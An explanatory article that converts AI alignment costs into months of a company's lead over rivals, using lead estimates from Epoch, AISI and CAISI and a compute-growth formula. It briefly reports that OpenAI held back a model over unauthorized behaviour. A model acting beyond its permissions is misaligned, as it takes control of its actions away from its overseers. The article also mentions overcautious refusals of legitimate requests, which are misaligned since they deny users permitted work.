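# Converting AI alignment costs into months of frontier lead time

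## What is being compared when alignment costs are set against a lead?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. It takes researchers' time and computing power, and sometimes makes the system slightly less capable. The alignment cost of a system, often called the alignment tax or safety tax, is whatever extra a developer spends or gives up to make the system safe. People usually measure a developer's lead over its rivals in months. A company has a six-month lead if its closest rival needs another six months to reach the capability the company has today. Suppose such a company is considering a safety measure that will use a tenth of its computing power, make its model slightly worse at mathematics, or delay a training run. Would the company still be ahead after adopting it?

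In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The essay also announces a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of Anthropic's next model. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Times Leader's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay and the lead are both lengths of time, so one can be subtracted from the other. But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These measures would have to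 be converted into time before they could be subtracted from a lead.

Plans for the future need the same rate. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes a strategy for a safety-minded company in the lead, assumes that the company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leadership is willing to slow down for several of those months. How much safety the slowdown adds depends on how long the safety work takes.

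### Three kinds of alignment cost

The standard definition of an alignment tax, in the Alignment Forum's entry *Alignment Tax*, covers developer time, extra computing power and lost performance, all relative to an unaligned alternative. Jan Leike's post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he was at OpenAI, sorts these costs into three kinds.

A performance tax is a loss of capability. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safety restrictions. These restrictions hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users, though Leike warns that the products also differed in other ways. Researchers have mostly measured this tax as a drop in benchmark scores, but Leike prefers to measure the extra compute the model would need at inference to make up the loss.

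Development taxes are effort and money, such as researchers' time, compute, and pay for the people who rate a model's answers. For InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that development cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost. This does not mean that development took 5–20% more time, because a second team working alongside the first adds to the cost but may not delay the finishing date. Most of the cost also did not depend on the size of the model, so the same effort on a larger model would have been a lower percentage.

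The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3, this was about nine months. OpenAI later cut it to about three by reusing data and code. Leike did not expect the saving to carry over to future models, since more capable models will at some point need new alignment techniques, which have to be developed first.

The figures belong to the GPT-3 generation and are a poor guide to the size of today's costs. The categories are still useful, partly because Leike ties each to the situation in which it matters. In a market where customers can easily switch, he thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. For AI systems that do alignment research inside a lab and don't compete for customers, he thinks a tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable. Time still matters there, because if alignment work falls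 behind capabilities, the remaining option is to slow down or pause, which requires rivals to coordinate.

### Performance, cost and date

Daniel Kokotajlo had already drawn a similar distinction in terms of competitiveness. His *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as rival systems, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready as soon as the others or not much later.

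He then imagines contests that reward different things. In one, an AI project reaches a level of performance at which its gains become self-reinforcing and give it a decisive advantage. A rival whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses. In another, AI transforms the economy over several decades, the most popular systems shape the outcome, and arriving first mostly doesn't matter. In a third, hostile factions manoeuvre against each other for almost a decade, and the side with the best AI advisers wins, regardless of their cost.

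Only date competitiveness is already measured in months. A performance loss is measured in benchmark points, and a development cost in dollars, staff or chip-hours. Comparing either with a lead requires another fact, such as how many points the leading models gain in a month or what else the chips would have done. Even a correct conversion can be of little use. In Kokotajlo's slow economic contest, a company could work out exactly how many months its safety programme delayed it and learn very little about whether it will win.

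Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, estimates the added time directly, so no conversion is needed. He compares a careful project, in a hurry but with a better than 25% chance of success, with one that takes every shortcut. Both have the same ideas and similar compute. By default, he claims, the careful project needs at least 50% more serial time (time for steps that must happen one after another) or two years more, whichever is less. By that rule, a three-month lead would cover the extra time only if the shortcut project took six months or less (calculated from his figures). He argues mostly by analogy with space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software written almost without bugs at 100 times the cost per line. He also lists likely sources of delay, including longer testing, slower approval of changes, and human reviewers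 who limit how fast the system can run. These arguments make a large delay plausible, but they don't measure one in an AI project. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn* starts from a similar expectation of added development time and concludes that a careful group needs more than a year of lead.

### The system that nobody built

Yudkowsky's corner-cutting project is hypothetical, which is typical of these comparisons. An alignment cost is a difference between two systems, and the developer has usually built only one of them, so estimating the cost requires a stand-in for the other.

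The most convenient baseline is the same model before its safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score afterwards, so an improvement is a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) makes the same comparison for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but counts only losses, so there is no tax if reasoning does not get worse. A model that gained two points would have a tax of minus two under the first definition and zero under the second. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that later safety training restored its safety but reduced its reasoning ability.

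Outsiders often have no earlier version of a finished model to test. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), researchers made unaligned versions of four openly available models by altering each model's weights, the numbers set by training, to remove the one internal direction most responsible for refusals. This leaves most other abilities intact, so comparing the two versions gives a fair idea of how much refusing reduces performance. The comparison can't show how much time alignment added, because the altered version comes from the same months of work as the original.

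A delay can be measured only against the schedule the developer would otherwise have followed. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece on Anthropic's six-week pause, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. A commenter under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on their later training stages anyway. If so, the pause delayed Anthropic by less than six weeks, perhaps not at all. This is speculation, but outsiders can't rule it out. Occasionally the less aligned system does exist, but then only its developer can make the comparison. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorized behaviour, although the model had become more persistent at its tasks, according to Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays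 latest model over security concerns*.

Comparing alignment costs with a lead requires one more baseline, which is what the rival is doing. If a hypothetical company with a six-month lead and its rival both stop for the same two months, the lead is still six months. Only costs that fall on the leader and not the follower reduce a lead. Regulation can help by making the follower bear costs too, and *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* describes how rules can put a price on unaligned approaches, much as environmental law made polluters pay. A cost that looks prohibitive when the rival is assumed to ignore alignment may be manageable if the actual rival bears most of it too.

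### When alignment pays for itself

Some alignment work makes a system more useful, so its performance tax is negative. The best-known example is InstructGPT. Human evaluators comparing answers to prompts from OpenAI's users preferred, on average, the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the larger model's prompt included worked examples. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers also preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size. Untuned models are hard to use because nobody has trained them to help. Leike adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions and wrongly refused requests, which may carry their own tax.

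*The case for a negative alignment tax* generalizes from such cases. Every major lab adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the rating-based method behind InstructGPT). The post presents this as evidence that the method benefits developers on balance, since some of those labs hardly seem to care about alignment as such. It expresses hope for more alignment techniques that developers must use just to keep up.

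Three replies to the post bear on estimates in months. One doubted that the alignment tax was really negative. If the raters had rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harmlessness, the model would probably have been more capable still, so rewarding harmlessness reduced capability, but the gains from rewarding helpfulness hid the loss. Another argued that if the lab knew a cheaper way to gain the same capability, its spending on alignment had an opportunity cost. A third distinguished the average effect of alignment work on usefulness from the gap in difficulty between building the easiest safe transformative AI and the easiest dangerous one. Alignment work can raise usefulness on average while the safe system remains much harder to build. The authors conceded this point, and a race depends more on the gap than on the average.

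More recent work does not establish whether alignment lowers or raises performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic data to the ordinary training mix, reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable. Even when alignment work clearly improves performance, it can still take months. Instruction training made GPT-3 far more useful but took nine months.

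### Shifts and slowdowns

Any conversion into lead time requires the concept of effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer doubles its chips and finds a method that gets the same result with half the computation, its effective compute quadruples. Alignment work can reduce either factor. Chips that run safety tests are not available to train the next model, and a developer that rejects an efficient algorithm because nobody could monitor the resulting system also gives up effective compute. According to Mathur, Anthropic now assesses the safety and monitorability of major algorithmic advances before using them in training.

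The critical path is the chain of steps that determines when a project finishes. Suppose a lab needs five weeks to get a new computing cluster running, and at the same time starts three weeks of safety checks on its training data. The checks take staff time but don't delay training. If they take seven weeks instead, training starts two weeks late.

If a measure does cause delay, its effect on a lead depends heavily on whether the delay happens once or keeps growing. A one-time delay puts a developer a fixed distance behind where it would have been but doesn't change its later speed. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival and both are progressing at the same rate. If the company stops for two months and then resumes at its old pace, its lead falls to four months and stays there.

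A slowdown lowers a developer's speed. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* expresses this as a loss of "effective serial speed", meaning how fast a developer moves towards its goals compared with how fast it would move if it ignored the danger from its own systems. One of its examples is a safety measure equivalent to a 20% slowdown of all the developer's labour and compute. If the same hypothetical company slows down by that much, each calendar month yields 0.8 months of progress. After ten months the company has lost two months, the same as in the one-time stop. After a year it has lost 2.4 months and its lead is down to 3.6. After thirty months the rival draws level. If the company lifts the measure after five months, the loss stays at one month.

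Real measures often fall somewhere between the two. Leike notes that a solution to alignment that worked for systems of any capability would have to be developed only once, whereas work that each new generation of models needs would recur. A short delay that recurs often enough is a slowdown. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. For a developer with a hypothetical three new models a year, that could add up to 42 days of delay annually. The true figure would be lower, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

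## What does a lead of some months mean, and how large are today's leads?

On a graph of capability over time, the leader's and follower's curves both rise, with the leader's above the follower's. The horizontal distance between the curves is the time lag, the number of months between the leader reaching a capability level and the follower reaching it. The vertical distance is the capability gap, the difference between their scores on the same date. For example, if the capability gap is 12 points and both gain 2 points a month, the time lag is six months.

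The gap in points can grow while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose the leader speeds up to 4 points a month and the follower does the same six months later. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap is now 24 points. A report that one country's models are falling further behind may therefore refer to points, to months or to both.

In practice the curves rise in steps, because a developer's best public score changes only when it releases a better model. Many estimates of leads use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from over 50 benchmarks into a single score per model. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

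### Looking backward and looking forward

A company considering a delay wants to know how long its rival will take to reach the company's present level. This forward-looking lag can't be observed yet. Most published estimates measure the backward-looking lag, which is the time since the leader passed the level of the follower's best model today. On the graph, the backward-looking lag runs left from the follower's latest point to the leader's curve, while the forward-looking lag runs right from the leader's latest point towards a part of the follower's curve that doesn't exist yet.

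If both sides improve at the same steady rate, the two lags are equal. Otherwise they can differ a lot. In the hypothetical 12-point gap, if the leader has been gaining 2 points a month, the backward-looking lag is six months. The follower will need eight months to reach the leader's present level if it gains 1.5 points a month from now on, but only four if it gains 3 points a month.

A backward-looking lag also does not reflect the leader's latest jump. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The release widened Kimi's gap to the frontier of released models from 6.5 to 9.9 ECI points (calculated from the scores that Epoch published in July 2026). Kimi's time lag did not change, because it depends on when the leaders had passed Kimi's level, which was months earlier.

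An analyst can get closer to the forward-looking figure by measuring the time from when the leader passes a capability level to when the follower does, but some of these gaps are still open. When Epoch AI compared US and Chinese models with data to December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. Leaving o3 out would remove a long gap from the record, and entering it as eight months would treat an open gap as closed. If the analyst sorts gaps by the leader's release date, recent leads will look short, because the only recent gaps that have closed are the short ones.

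Dating each gap by when the follower closed it avoids this bias. In Epoch's July 2026 scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on January 27, 2026, is above o3. The o3 gap therefore lasted a little over nine months and counts towards the January 2026 figure. Kimi K2.5 may have been less far behind than that, since it may have passed some US models released after o3. The method still can't show how long the current leader's newest model will stay ahead.

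### Closed models over open-weight models

"The lead" in AI may refer to the gap between closed and open-weight models, between the United States and China, or between the leading company and its nearest rival. A figure for one of these gaps is often a poor guide to the others.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points between January 1 and May 28, 2026. The 90% confidence interval for the point gap is 7 to 11, but Epoch gives no interval for the lag in months. For each day in that window, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for noise in the scores, it resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of these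 recalculations.

That is a generous rule, and noisier scores make it more generous, because a significant difference becomes harder to show. If Epoch required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the lag would be six months. The stricter rule seems the better guide for a company that wants to know how long it can delay before a rival catches up, while four months is the more cautious assumption. An Epoch AI estimate from October 2025 gave a lag of three months and about 7 points, but it averaged over almost three years, so the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

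Estimates for particular skills are a little higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts open-weight models 6–7 months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. The leading open-weight model for cyber was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. That test uses only three furniture builds, so it is weak evidence about general capability.

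In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag in cyber capabilities was 4–7 months, down from the 6–10 months it measured for most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each covering a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from just under seven months earlier. AISI considers the attack simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

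The upper end of the 4–7 month range applies to the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other open-weight model AISI tested, did worse in the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had never led on cyber. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### The United States over China

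Until recently, comparing US with Chinese models was nearly the same as comparing closed with open-weight models, because almost all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading US models were closed. The two comparisons are starting to differ. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which has the highest Chinese score in Epoch's July 2026 table, is available only through Alibaba's servers. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) also says that Chinese labs seem to be keeping their best models proprietary.

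Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, with the longest being the time China took to pass GPT-4. Epoch treated scores within one point of each other as equal. In the July 2026 table, Qwen3.7-Max scores 153.19. The US frontier was last within a point of that on December 10, 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. By the same rule, China was 6.6 months behind on released models at the end of June 2026 (calculated from Epoch's scores).

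The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated the US lead over China at about eight months. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then. CAISI used a method from school examinations, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It then fitted trend lines through the leading US and Chinese models. On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 28, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

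CAISI and Epoch agree about DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old, and the two models are only 0.27 points apart on Epoch's ECI. Epoch's lag for open-weight models over nearly the same period is shorter, at four months. This is mainly because it follows whichever open-weight model is best on each day, which in late April was Kimi K2.6, and because Epoch's rule for when a model has caught up is generous.

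Other recent statements are less precise. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that US systems are "at least several months ahead" but called such estimates necessarily uncertain. The paper argues for tighter export controls, which Anthropic hopes could secure a lead of 12–24 months, so its estimate is not a neutral measurement. In August, the US congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department that Chinese models were potentially only 3–6 months behind, and urged CAISI to keep studying them (Khanna, 2026). Most recently, Ahmed (2026) wrote in November that the lag may reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) take effect.

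### One company over another

For a company deciding on a delay, the lead that matters most is usually its lead over the next company. Epoch's scores can be used to estimate Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. For each Anthropic model that raised the company's own best score, the lead is the number of days between its release and that of the first OpenAI model with a higher score.

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic trailed by 111 days with Claude Opus 4.1, 166 with Sonnet 4.5 and 109 with Opus 4.5. In 2026 the lag was much shorter. Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February as a slightly higher-scoring OpenAI model. Opus 4.7 was 42 days behind in April, Opus 4.8 was 35 days behind in May, and Claude Fable 5 was 47 days behind in June (all calculated from Epoch's July table). These lags fit Amodei's remark that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

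Some of these lags depend on fractions of a point. Opus 4.5 scored 149.62 and GPT-5 scored 150.00. If scores within one point count as equal, as in Epoch's comparison of countries, Anthropic's 109-day lag behind OpenAI in November 2025 falls to zero, as does Fable 5's 47-day lag. For companies this close, the lag in the first half of 2026 is best given as a range of zero to seven weeks.

When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19, OpenAI had passed that model's score only two weeks earlier. Google's later models in the table did not score higher, so by June 30 its lag had grown to 4.8 months.

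| Lead, on released models | Estimate | Period or date | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open-weight | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule); 8 points, 90% interval 7–11 | January–May 2026 | ECI | Epoch AI |
| Closed over open-weight, cyber only | 4–7 months | July 2026 | Short tasks and simulated attacks | AISI |
| Closed over open-weight, cyber only | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Epoch's cyber index | Epoch AI |
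| US over China | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | 2023–2025 | ECI | Epoch AI |
| US over China | About 8 months | May 2026 | CAISI's benchmark suite | CAISI |
| US over China | 6.6 months | June 30, 2026 | ECI | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| US over China | Up to 9 months | November 2026 | Press analysis | Ahmed |
| OpenAI over Anthropic | 0–7 weeks | February–June 2026 | ECI | Calculated from Epoch AI |
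| OpenAI over Google | 4.8 months | June 30, 2026 | ECI | Calculated from Epoch AI |

### Why time at the top is not a lead

People sometimes use the time a model holds the highest ECI score as a proxy for its company's lead. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days. The 17 leading models after it, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none reached 100 days.

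Epoch counts the days from one record to the next, even when the same company sets both, so the seven-week figure doesn't measure how far ahead the leading company is. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI replaced it with o1, which led for another 98, so OpenAI led for 194 days without a break. Combining successive records by the same company gives the following periods in the lead since June 2024 (calculated from Epoch's dates and scores).

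| Company with the highest released ECI score | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | March 25, 2025 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | November 18, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | Still leading on June 30, 2026 | 201 so far |

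The median length of the five finished spells is 84 days, or 12 weeks, but it is a poor summary of so few spells, since two lasted about three weeks and two lasted over six months. OpenAI held the top spot for 83% of the two years.

OpenAI's latest spell in first place may already have ended. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Epoch had ranked Claude Fable 5 first with a score of 161, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. By those scores, OpenAI's spell ended after 180 days. Epoch recalculates the index when it adds models and benchmarks, and by July the scores were 161.00 for Claude Fable 5 and 161.29 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The two models' confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so neither ranking is well supported.

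The number of days a company spends on top, even if counted correctly, does not measure its lead. A company that always releases its next model two weeks before its rival can stay on top for years with a lead of only two weeks. Something close to this happened in the first half of 2026. OpenAI was on top for 201 days, but Anthropic's new flagships were never more than about seven weeks behind. If OpenAI had relied on the 201-day figure and paused for three months, it would probably have lost first place.

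### Release dates and unreleased models

All these figures depend on when companies release their models. A follower's lag grows by one day every day between releases, then drops suddenly. On May 18, 2026, China was six months behind the US on the ECI. The next day Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag fell to 5.2 months. By the end of June it was 6.6 months (calculated from Epoch's scores, counting scores within one point as equal). A lag measured on the day of the follower's release is the lowest it will be until the follower's next release. AISI's 4–7 months are measured this way, since AISI counts from one release date to another. Epoch's four months are an average over all the days in the period, which is fairer to the leader.

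Unreleased models are harder to correct for. Epoch AI notes that closed labs sometimes keep their strongest models to themselves, out of caution or for business reasons, so its estimate may be too low. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. A model with effects that large would matter in any comparison of companies, but Epoch's July table, which shows Anthropic several weeks behind OpenAI in April and May, lists an early version of Mythos without a score.

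If we know how long each company waits between finishing and releasing a model, we can correct for these delays. The lead in internal models equals the lead in released models plus the leader's wait minus the follower's wait. Suppose the leader is two months ahead on released models and waits five months before each release, while its rival waits one. The leader is then six months ahead internally. If the rival waits longer than the leader, it may be ahead internally even though it trails on released models.

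If a company holds back a finished model for two extra months of safety testing while its researchers keep using it, its released lead falls by two months, but its internal lead may not fall at all. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra would make the company appear to fall behind in public rankings, whether or not it slowed OpenAI's research. The released lead is the right one to watch in a race for customers, but the internal lead is more relevant to the contest Kokotajlo imagined, where an AI project's gains become self-reinforcing. Outsiders have no good measurement of the internal lead.

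### Benchmarks, rankings and distilled models

A developer can train its model with particular public benchmarks in mind and choose which results to publish. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much this may matter. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the model was about level with US models from two months earlier. On CAISI's own suite, which CAISI fixed in advance and which included non-public tests, it was level with a model from eight months earlier.

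In software tests, the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 was larger on a private benchmark than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Some of this difference may come from the tasks themselves and not from their secrecy. But Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do relatively worse on private benchmarks, and concludes that its own estimate of the lag may be too short. AISI did not tune its test setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underrates them slightly. This smaller error would make the lag look too long.

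Distillation could have a similar effect to training for benchmarks. A follower that learns from a leader's answers may match the leader on ordinary questions but fall short on harder work. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from US models this way, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A follower that relies on distillation also depends on the leader's progress, which limits how much the leader gains or loses by slowing down.

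The size of a lead can depend heavily on the test. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on text and beat both Sol and Claude Fable 5 at front-end coding on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. By that measure the US had almost no lead. But Kimi K3 was far behind on cyber tests by AISI and CAISI. The Decoder reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the leading US models. On another test, leading US models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. The article suggests distillation as a possible reason. CAISI gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wide confidence interval because the score was based only on those 41 tasks.

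According to The Korea Times, Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth by mid-September on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks. Its rank fell because several US companies released new models, not because it got worse. A new model can push an older one down a place by scoring only slightly higher, so a fall of six places can't be converted into months.

Whether the US lead over China is growing depends on the measure. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's results show the US pulling away, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap. The article adds that CAISI, as a government body, likely has a political agenda. That is a reason for caution, though fixing the tests in advance limits how much an agenda could affect the result. A simpler explanation for the disagreement is that the two measures use different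 tests and scales.

For a race to build AI that speeds up AI research, the best measure would be how much each developer's models speed up its own research, but none of the estimates above measures that. The ECI is the closest substitute because it is broad. Cyber results are less suitable, and AISI warns against applying its 4–7 month figure to other capabilities.

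## How does extra compute turn into months?

Suppose a safety measure makes a developer use 10% more compute to train a model of a given capability. If all the developer's chips are already in use, the delay is the time its effective compute takes to grow by 10%.

Let g be the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Let T be the overhead, meaning the extra compute as a share of what the model would otherwise have needed. After t years the developer has g^t times its present effective compute, so it can train the model once g^t = 1 + T. Solving for t and multiplying by 12 gives:

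delay in months = 12 × ln(1 + T) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year and the measure doubles the compute needed (T = 100%), the delay is 12 × 0.693 / 3.401, or 2.4 months. Doubling the requirement a second time adds another 2.4 months.

A safety measure may instead take a fixed share of the chips. A company that gives up a tenth of its training compute has nine-tenths left, so to do the same training it needs 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much compute as before, an overhead of 11%. If it gives up half, the overhead is 100%.

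### How fast effective compute grows

The growth rate g is the growth of physical compute multiplied by the growth of algorithmic efficiency. The usual figure for physical compute is fivefold a year, from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It applies to the final training runs of the most compute-intensive models, which are not always the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most about 1.6 times a year (calculated from Epoch's figures).

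Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. An often-cited 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, using models from 2012 to 2023, found that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects similar figures, including Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and got a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold when later training stages are included, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. Its author adds that his estimate might change from day to day.

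The highest estimates measure something slightly different, which is how quickly later developers reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. They come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level on a capability index, the paper fits a trend over time to the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. The compute required fell 16-fold a year for the median level and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average. Followers have an advantage over the leader because they know the result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs.

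The 16–60 range is also shaky. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* pointed out that estimates for individual capability levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. The critic also suspected that the result depended on two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, but withdrew that objection after the author reran the analysis without them and got 16 and 44 times. Other problems remain, such as later models being better tuned to the benchmarks.

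The table combines fivefold physical growth with each algorithmic estimate. All the delays are calculated from the formula.

| Overhead on training compute | g = 5 (no algorithmic progress) | g = 15 (3× a year) | g = 30 (6× a year) | g = 80 (16× a year, catch-up) | g = 300 (60× a year, catch-up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 days | 1.3 days | 1.1 days | 0.8 days | 0.6 days |
| 10% | 0.7 months | 0.4 months | 0.3 months | 0.3 months | 0.2 months |
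| 25% | 1.7 months | 1.0 months | 0.8 months | 0.6 months | 0.5 months |
| 50% | 3.0 months | 1.8 months | 1.4 months | 1.1 months | 0.9 months |
| 100% (double) | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months | 1.9 months | 1.5 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 17.2 months | 10.2 months | 8.1 months | 6.3 months | 4.8 months |

The logarithm makes the result fairly insensitive to g. Raising g twentyfold, from 15 to 300, only halves the delay from a doubling of compute. The middle columns apply to a leader's own delay, since the catch-up rates describe followers. With Epoch's tenfold guess, g is 50 and a doubling adds 2.1 months. If physical compute grows by only 1.6 times a year, a doubling adds 3.7 months with sixfold algorithmic progress and 5.4 months with threefold.

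By this method, small overheads cause very little delay. At g = 30, an overhead would have to reach 58% to cause a delay of seven weeks, which was the upper end of OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on released models in the first half of 2026.

### A check that skips the split

The estimates of physical and algorithmic growth are both uncertain, so a version of the formula that needs neither is useful. Ho and colleagues put models on a single capability scale, the one behind the ECI but in different units. In families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, they found that capability rose on average by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Doubling compute therefore adds 0.168 × 0.693, or 0.116 units.

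The best released models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, gaining 0.116 units takes 2.5 months, very close to the 2.4 months in the table. The implied g is about 26.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sixfold algorithmic estimate relies on the same 0.168. The check does give some support to the physical growth rate, because if g is 26 and algorithms supply a factor of six, physical compute supplies about 4.5. The 0.168 also comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, whose values run from 0.12 to 0.20. Across that range, a doubling corresponds to 1.8 to 3.0 months. Ho and colleagues also found signs that the frontier sped up in April 2024, to 0.689 units a year, and at that speed a doubling would correspond to 2.0 months (all calculated from their figures).

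Two to three months per doubling therefore seems a reasonable estimate for a leading developer, though it could be five months if physical compute or algorithms are improving slowly.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes steady growth, but algorithmic gains come in jumps. Epoch AI estimates that the training methods behind reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. This is how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 while probably using less training compute. If a developer rejected a new technique of the same value because nobody could monitor the resulting model, the developer's overhead would be 900%, or a delay of 8.1 months at g = 30. A decision like this could cause a far longer delay than testing the final model. The growth rate may also change if AI speeds up research, and the same overhead would then equal a different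 number of months.

The formula also assumes that the developer can only wait for its compute to grow, though it could instead run the same chips for longer. For a hypothetical 90-day training run, getting 10% more compute this way would take nine more days, about the same as the ten-day wait the formula gives at g = 30. Doubling the compute would take 90 more days, which is longer than the 74-day wait.

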